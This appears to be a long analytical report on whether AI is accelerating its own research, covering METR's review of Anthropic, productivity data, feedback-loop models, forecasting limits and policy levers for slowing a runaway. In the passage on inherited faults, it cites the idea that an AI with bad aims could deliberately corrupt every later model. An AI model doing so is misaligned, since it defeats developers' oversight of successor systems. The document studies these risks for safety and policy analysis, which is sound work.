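METR's finding also bears on the dispute about chips. If $\sigma$ were 1/2, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research on a fixed supply of chips, so algorithmic progress could not have sped up 2.5-fold. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the most pessimistic estimates of $\sigma$ are probably wrong. The evidence does not rule out middling estimates, because at 5/7 about 11 times as much labour would produce that speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* computation, so the supply of chips for experiments may also have grown faster than before.

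### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

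Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For example, METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or chips would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

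Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, and one team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR has also criticised the company publicly, finding in a May review (METR, 2026) that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence about risk because of its sample, questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

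*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

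### More code and more agents

The companies' own figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. OpenAI's president has also said AI writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

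Anthropic considers the eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity over quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Such fixes benefit customers but may do nothing to improve the next model. Anthropic's engineers also now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

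Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the eightfold figure is still informative. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, although many Anthropic staff believe Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

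OpenAI's staff have taken up agents even faster. The share of research computing that OpenAI devotes to internal coding help grew 100-fold in the six months to July. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The median researcher was then using about $600 of agent time a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

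The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that agent work per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 5.7 days for each calendar day. This measures the work put into research, not its results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still counts as a full day's work. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. The Russian report also states that the leading models tracked by OpenAI's version of the Epoch index have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable and their periods overlap.

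### Whether people work faster

A 2025 experiment shows how badly people can misjudge their own productivity. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest.

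METR's evidence from 2026 comes from a survey instead. Between February and April, 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Together, the two studies don't show a measured change from a loss to a gain, because the trial timed people's work while the survey collected their opinions. The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong about how AI had affected their own speed. AI probably does speed up such work now, but the survey can't show by how much.

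Anthropic's research staff gave a higher median figure in March, about four times. Redwood Research is sceptical of it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from a representative sample.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research employees what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, which is equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase in staff. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, that increase would make research only about 30% faster,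 and the answer about computing power implies about 20%.

Both are far below a doubling. The respondents may have been reluctant to give up colleagues, and OpenAI's agents may help less than Anthropic's best internal model. But people probably answer more carefully when choosing between agents and colleagues than when asked for a multiplier, so the low answers are a reason to doubt the 12-fold one.

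### AI as the researcher

Other tests let AI do the research itself, and it does best when someone else has defined the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't carry over to real training runs, but the improvement between models is large.

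In another test, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

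Neither test required Claude to decide what was worth studying. Anthropic still counts this judgement as a human strength, but it has some evidence that Claude's is improving. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers chose a poor next step, and asked Claude what to do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It rated the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices better only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't usually tell which kind of moment they are in, so the results do not show that they should follow Claude's advice.

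OpenAI found similar unevenness in everyday work. Its agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. These rates partly reflect which tasks people choose to hand over. The company's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ones.

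METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to figures Anthropic gave in June, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could then measure. Across models, the time it took for the horizon to double had fallen from about seven months to four. These are software tasks, so a long horizon is weak evidence that a model can choose which research to do.

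These figures end in the spring of 2026, so they can't show whether progress became drastically faster that summer, as Amodei thought. The first three Claude models alone don't show an acceleration either, since the horizon grew more than 20-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

### A jump, a faster trend or a strengthening loop

Progress can take very different paths after a year in which it doubles. The table shows three ways an index that used to rise by 15 points a year could rise by 29 in a year.

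| Points gained | One-time jump | Faster steady trend | Feedback that strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Second quarter | 17.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Third quarter | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Fourth quarter | 3.8 | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| Whole year | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Following year | 15 | 29 | 96 |

A single discovery or an unusually large model could cause a jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. A one-time rollout of an equally useful assistant to every researcher could produce a faster steady trend. If feedback strengthens, each better model makes the next improvement come sooner, but the yearly total doesn't show this acceleration because most of the gain comes near the end of the year.

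Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence in three that progress had sped up since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off improvement and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch could not determine the rate precisely because several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well.

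A total's growth rate can rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

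Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend, so they don't fit an explanation of steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The public models alone could be explained that way. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate, which is what strengthening feedback would look like, but warns that the pattern could be noise. thezvi notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but METR's confidence interval easily covers both figures.

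Even a lasting doubling would not show that loop strength had passed 1. If outside inputs grow steadily, a loop strength of 0.5 is enough to produce a doubling, and the rough calibration of 9% a point implied 0.56. A loop stronger than 1 would also produce a doubling before growth sped up further, and METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns. Telling whether loop strength was above or below 1 would take several more generations of models, along with figures on how quickly Anthropic's staff, data and chips for experiments grew over that period.

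## Whether a runaway could be predicted

AI feedback might be harder to predict than ordinary economic change, because feedback that enlarges improvements in AI also enlarges errors in forecasting them. A small forecasting error stays small in a steadily growing economy, but it gets larger if growth is running away, as the lucky 10% lead did in the earlier three-case example.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects fully automated AI research to lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely this was.

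The predicted date of a runaway depends far more on the exponent $p$, which sets the strength of the feedback, than on today's level of capability. If growth starts at 50% a year, a 10% error in today's level changes the date of the blow-up by only about ten weeks. At the same starting growth rate, capability becomes infinite after four years if $p$ is 1.5, after ten years if it is 1.2, after 20 years if it is 1.1, and never if it is 1 or less. A useful forecast therefore depends on measuring the strength of the feedback early.

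### Different endings, similar beginnings

After one year, the three curves are at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. If measurements can be 10% too high or too low, a reading of 1.65 fits all three. By year two, the runaway curve is far enough ahead to be distinguished from the other two despite a 10% error.

But this assumes the forecaster knows that all three curves started at 50% a year. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the starting pace from the same imprecise data. In the next table, each curve has a starting pace that brings it to 2.72 after two years.

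| Year | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 1 | $p$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 4.48 | 5.96 |
| 4 | 5.28 | 7.39 | 22 |
| 5 | 6.87 | 12.2 | 3,750 |

The runaway now starts as the slowest curve, growing at 39% a year, compared with 65% for the one that later falls behind. Errors of 10% hide the difference for the first two years. By year three the runaway can be told apart, about two years before it becomes infinite. If everything happened ten times as fast, the warning time would be about 11 weeks.

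Real measurements are less precise than this. METR's alternative estimates of the speedup in progress at Anthropic ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Chan and colleagues report 90% ranges for the returns to research in three subfields of AI, and two of the three ranges include values above and below 1. On this evidence, fully automated research could either slow down or keep accelerating.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

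Even perfect measurements of capability might not reveal when loop strength passes 1. Burtsev shows this by following a small lead, such as one from a lucky discovery that puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path. If $\xi$ is the size of the lead, it changes according to

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + vg\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

Here $v$ is the pace of progress, $\sigma$ is how quickly each advance makes the next one harder, $g$ is how much a gain in AI adds to research, and $\tau$ is the delay before that gain starts to help. The first term shrinks the lead, because when AI is ahead, some of the easier discoveries have already been made. The second term increases the lead by an amount that depends on how large it was a time $\tau$ earlier.

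Loop strength, $R$, is $g/\sigma$. When it is close to 1, the lead grows at a rate of about

$$\frac{v\sigma(R-1)}{1+v\sigma R\tau}.$$

This rate is zero at the threshold, where the loop strength $R$ is 1, and rises smoothly from there. A longer delay makes it rise more slowly. Suppose rising difficulty alone would cut a lead by 63% in a year and the delay is six months. With a loop strength of 0.9, the lead eventually shrinks by about 7% a year. At 1.1, it grows by about 7% a year and takes almost 11 years to double. Few people would notice the difference on a graph of AI progress. At 2, the lead grows by about 70% a year, but AI may have passed the threshold several generations earlier.

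Fast progress can also be mistaken for a runaway, because extra money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing loop strength. In the equation, the pace $v$ multiplies both terms, so a higher pace speeds up the wearing down and the building up by the same factor.

Studying one company at a time could also miss the threshold. In Burtsev's model, an industry can have a loop strength above 1 even when every company in it is below 1. If two companies each have a loop strength of 0.6, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's advances, perhaps through published papers or staff who change jobs, their combined loop strength is 1.1. An auditor who measured only what each company's AI did for that company would find a loop strength of 0.6 at both.

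### What a stretch of data can establish

Ord raises the more basic problem that whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the pace of progress changes with capability at every level, including levels no AI has reached. Suppose $p$ is 1.5 until capability reaches 64 and 1 from then on. Growth looks like a runaway until capability reaches 64, then becomes exponential. If $p$ is instead 0.5 up to 64 and 2 above it, growth that looked gradual becomes a runaway once capability passes 64.

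Measured returns therefore can't show whether growth will be singular without a strong assumption about the rest of the curve. Ord still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against. But measurements of intelligence are too rough to settle cases near the threshold.

A rising growth rate doesn't settle whether AI capability would become infinite at some date. If capability grew at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, many economic models would imply that it would. Ord points out that the same figures fit the curve $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every date, though it rises more than 1,300-fold in the first year.

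### How the scale changes the curve

The shape of a growth curve also depends on what its vertical axis measures. In Thorstad's chess example, steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. If we measure the share of games won instead, the same progress seems to be slowing to a stop. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that gains 100 Elo rating points a year on an opponent that never improves.

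| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Some scales can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, then becomes infinite in year five, when the success rate reaches 100%.

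Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, however long they took, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

The scale used to extrapolate a trend can change a forecast by almost a year. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Two data points aren't enough to tell which growth pattern the share is following. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it passes 90% in October 2026. If the odds grow by the same percentage each month instead, which gives an S-shaped curve, it passes 90% around the end of 2026. If it rises by five percentage points a month, it reaches that level in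 September 2027.

Ord finds that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the scale. If two measures always grow without limit together, such as a quantity and its logarithm, then either both reach infinity at a finite date or neither does. Whether growth is faster than exponential, which is what people usually look for on a graph, can still differ between two such measures.

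### What forecasters expect

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events (METR, 2025). Respondents estimated the chance that effective computing power would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be roughly a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

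Both groups then considered a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the specialists' hardly changed, at 20.5%. METR takes this as a sign that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The superforecasters would become less sceptical, but neither group would expect an acceleration.

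The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It would also be hard to tell from a single outcome whether 8% or 20% had been the better forecast.

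Clark forecasts a different event, giving at least a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a 30% chance for 2027. These estimates don't conflict with the 20% in METR's survey, because AI could do all the research without making it three times as fast.

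Interviews show more clearly where the uncertainty lies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions differed on what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself.

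One scientist at a leading AI company called that point "an event horizon", beyond which it was impossible to see, but thought the approach to it could be quite predictable. If AI's time horizon kept doubling, "you can put it on a calendar", with perhaps five more doublings needed to reach 40 hours. The date would still depend on the pace, since five doublings take 20 months at four months each and almost three years at seven. Another researcher rejected the idea of a sudden transition and expected something "much more gradual".

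In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs there. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews also took place about a year before METR found that AI had probably doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

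### Why trends may be enough

The recent record supports those who expect AI to remain predictable. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". According to Clark's figures, the time horizon of leading models rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024. Someone with no theory of how AI research works could have extended that trend by another year and predicted the six hours that Clark reports for 2025.

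The prediction depended on choosing the right stretch of the trend. In METR's longer record, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, which would have predicted tasks of just over two hours. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and a tentative extension of that pace suggests that AI will complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Progress looks regular within each stretch, but the faster pace was hard to foresee from the earlier one.

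More elaborate forecasts have been less steady. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gave one forecaster's median date for a superhuman AI programmer as 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. A month later, after a change to the model, the median was 2029 and the range was 2026 to 2052. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. According to the title of the group's November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the explosion looks likely "in 2027 After All".

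Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but the first revision came from changing the model, which suggests that the date depended heavily on their assumptions. Superforecasters also sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

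Simple trends have predicted progress well so far. That record is evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research, because it comes from a period when people did most of the work and the supply of chips grew quickly. In Burtsev's model, progress would still look regular just after loop strength passed 1.

Economic forecasting is similarly better at long-run trends than at crises. Someone who predicted in 1929 that American income per person would grow by about 2% a year over the following century would have done well so far, but that forecast would have been useless for 1933. Few economists foresaw the financial crisis of 2008 even a year ahead.

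Long-run forecasts remained roughly accurate despite the Great Depression because the economy eventually returned to near its old path. AI forecasters can count on a similar correction only while loop strength stays below 1. Above 1, AI progress would not return to its earlier path, and forecasting it would be more like predicting how far a crisis will spread.

### Measurements that would help

Bank regulators can check how much banks have borrowed, even though they can't predict the date of the next crisis. The equivalent for AI is to measure the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating it repeatedly and extrapolating to when it might cross 1.

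The estimates would have to be fairly precise. If loop strength were estimated at 0.5 one year and 0.7 the next, a straight line through the two estimates would reach 1 after another 18 months. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.1, the answer would range from six months to never. More frequent estimates would narrow this range, provided they did not all share the same error.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report what share of their technical advances AI produces. Burtsev would also measure how much of AI's work survives testing and reaches the next model, and how much one company's gains help the others. The most telling sign in Burtsev's model is whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. Some companies already publish figures on automated research, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. They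 also acknowledge that nobody has defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to say when one has begun.

Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers. If the generation time, meaning the time between an improvement and the next one it helped to make, fell from six months to three, outsiders could see that the loop was speeding up without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence. They would not learn from this how much each turn of the loop adds.

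## Whether a runaway could be slowed or stopped

Engineers control self-amplifying feedback every day in nuclear reactors, which Yudkowsky has used as a comparison for AI. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away when this factor is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

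*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Fermi raised the neutron multiplication factor to 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

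That is very slow for a chain reaction. In a graphite reactor, a neutron typically causes the next split within about a thousandth of a second. At a factor of 1.0006, each doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so if every neutron had been that quick, the radioactivity would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, growing by 82% a second. It actually grew by about 0.6% a second, because roughly 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, often several seconds after the atom splits. The quick neutrons alone had a factor of only 0.994, so the reaction could not grow without the late ones. This gave Fermi minutes to push a control rod back in. At a factor of 1.02, the quick neutrons alone could have kept the reaction growing, and it would have doubled about 20 times a second.

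AI research also has built-in delays, since training a new model can take months. A loop strength slightly above 1 would leave people years to respond, if they noticed. But a new scaffold takes effect within seconds. If such quick changes could push loop strength above 1 by themselves, training time would no longer slow the runaway. Ord doubts that they could, because each one changes so little of the system.

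The comparison is too flattering to AI developers, though. Fermi predicted which 12-inch withdrawal of a control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. Nobody can make that kind of prediction for AI, because fairly small changes in the assumptions move the estimated loop strength between about 0.2 and 1.2. If Anyone Builds It credits Fermi's understanding, not any safety procedure, with preventing a disaster. It adds that even nuclear physicists got things wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because the bomb's designers had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

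A reactor is also easier to adjust than AI research. The number of neutrons can rise 16,000-fold with hardly any effect on the multiplication factor, which depends mainly on the uranium, the graphite and the position of the rods. In AI research, growth in a model's capability also changes the strength of the feedback, because a more capable model can do more of the research. Developers might have to keep weakening some other part of the loop just to hold the strength of the feedback constant.

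### Slow laws, inherited faults and rivals

Most economic change leaves years for firms to redesign their factories, workers to learn new trades and parliaments to pass laws. Some market runaways moved faster, but an institution outside the feedback loop, such as an exchange or a central bank, usually had the power to step in.

Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years it might take to prepare a law. But a detailed law passed in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks, Amodei writes, because nobody knew then what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore favoured regulating developers' safety practices through laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results.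 By June 2026 Amodei thought that the risks were clear enough for binding rules and that governments were at least a year behind.

AI faults can also outlast the model they first appear in, because a faulty model, unlike a car with bad brakes, may help to build its successor. Anthropic warns that rare faults could become more common this way, and Ord adds that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every later one.

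This danger also has a threshold, which is crossed when each fault in a model leads to more than one in the next. Suppose each fault would cause 1.5 faults in the next model if nobody checked. If checks catch half of them, each fault leads to 0.75, and after ten generations only about 6% of the original number remain. If checks catch only a quarter, each fault leads to 1.125, and the number more than triples. Faster generations could push the process over the threshold by leaving less time for each check. Nobody has measured these numbers. Anthropic considers it possible that capable models will find better ways to remove faults than people have, or will be wise enough to stop if they can't.

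In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warns that developers might ask each AI to refine the definition of "better" that its successor should meet. After a few generations, the result could differ greatly from what anyone first intended. Zittrain thinks this also shows how hard it is to start the process at all.

Competition makes it harder to spend time on such checks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each does worst by holding back alone. If a company four months ahead of its rival stopped for six months, it would restart two months behind. Firms in every industry worry about rivals, but a stronger AI feedback loop makes the worry more reasonable, because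 a small lead tends to grow when the loop strength is above 1.

Governments can reason in the same way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the same proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to Amodei, the two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them share warnings but would not slow either country down.

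### A loop that somebody can switch off

In one respect, AI should be easier to control than an economy. Economic growth comes from billions of people's decisions, and no one can switch it off. The most advanced AI research takes place in a few companies and depends on chips in large data centres. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate frontier AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time.

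Companies can stop their own work. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while staff put new safeguards in place. These pauses show that halting a training run is technically simple. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause for a year, because rivals could overtake it in that time.

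In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Withdrawing a model from customers does not necessarily stop the feedback, because the company may still be able to use it for research.

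A halt across several countries would need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use equipment with many other purposes. An inspector could see that a large data centre was running, but not whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions. Countries have built inspection systems for other technologies, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that the infrastructure and trust behind them took decades to develop.

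Concentration also becomes less useful for enforcing a halt as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If software progress cuts the requirement to a third every year, the same model will need about 11,000 chips in two years. If it cuts the requirement to a tenth every year, 1,000 will be enough, and far more organisations could train the model. A halt would therefore be easiest to enforce early, before a runaway became visible.

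Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that ways of reversing course might exist, but that people could be unwilling to use them because very capable AI would offer advances that some would think it immoral to give up. A government that halted AI research after hospitals and banks had come to rely on steady improvements would face far more opposition than one that acted now.

### Slowing the pace or weakening the feedback

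A government that wanted to intervene would have to choose which part of the loop to change. Burtsev distinguishes measures that change the pace of research, such as limits on spending or hardware, from measures that change the feedback itself. The second group includes limits on how much of AI's work enters the next model, how quickly one development cycle follows another, and how far improvements spread between companies.

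The table uses Burtsev's equation for a small lead. It starts with a loop strength of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, and assumes that rising difficulty alone would cut a lead by 63% in a year.

| Measure | Loop strength | Yearly change in a small lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | grows 34% |
| Halve the pace of research | 1.5 | grows 20% |
| Double the length of a cycle | 1.5 | grows 24% |
| Add 14 days to each cycle | 1.5 | grows 33% |
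| Halve the share of AI's work that enters the next model | 0.75 | shrinks 16% |

Halving the pace helps, since the lead then takes 3.8 years to double instead of 2.4. But the process still amplifies itself, and only the last measure brings loop strength below 1. Burtsev counts the delay from longer cycles as part of the feedback. This delay limits how fast a lead can grow but doesn't change the threshold. The 14-day row corresponds to Anthropic's new waiting period, which makes almost no difference with six-month cycles but would matter much more if a cycle took only a month.

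Limits on hardware can still delay superintelligence by years. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as artificial general intelligence. If the world has twice the computing power that general intelligence needs when it arrives, and the supply grows by about 28% a year, superintelligence follows after almost 16 years instead of 12. The supply of AI chips has recently grown much faster than that, so only a severe shortage or a deliberate cap would cause such a delay. A cap might also weaken the feedback, if AI researchers could no longer run the experiments they needed.

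Limits on AI's role in designing new models are harder to enforce than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell how much of a model's design came from AI. A company could also formally comply by having its staff approve thousands of AI proposals they had barely read.

### When one company holds back

Because advances spread between companies, restraint by one of them is less effective. In the earlier example, two companies each had a loop strength of 0.6 and gained another 0.5 from each other's advances, so together they reached 1.1. A third company of the same kind raises the total to 1.6. If one of the three then gives up AI research completely, it falls behind, and the other two are still at 1.1, which is enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

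If all three companies carried on but halved their internal feedback, the total would be 1.3, which is also too high. Cutting what each company gains from each of the others from 0.5 to 0.15 would instead lower the total to 0.9. In this example, limiting the spread between companies is enough and halving internal feedback is not, but the opposite would be true if the links between companies were weaker.

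Burtsev compares three hypothetical AI industries. Closed laboratories that share little take 16.5 years to reach superintelligence, while laboratories that exchange ideas freely take 12.6 years, despite 20% less research effort and longer cycles. Rival international blocs that put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories are the first to reach general intelligence, after 9 years, but take 13.4 years to reach superintelligence, longer than the open laboratories. These dates are not forecasts, and nobody has measured how much AI companies gain from one another's advances.

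More secrecy would have drawbacks. Amodei hopes companies will copy one another's safety methods, which they can do only if someone publishes them. Outsiders would also find it harder to check what a secretive company was doing, and the leading company might pull further ahead.

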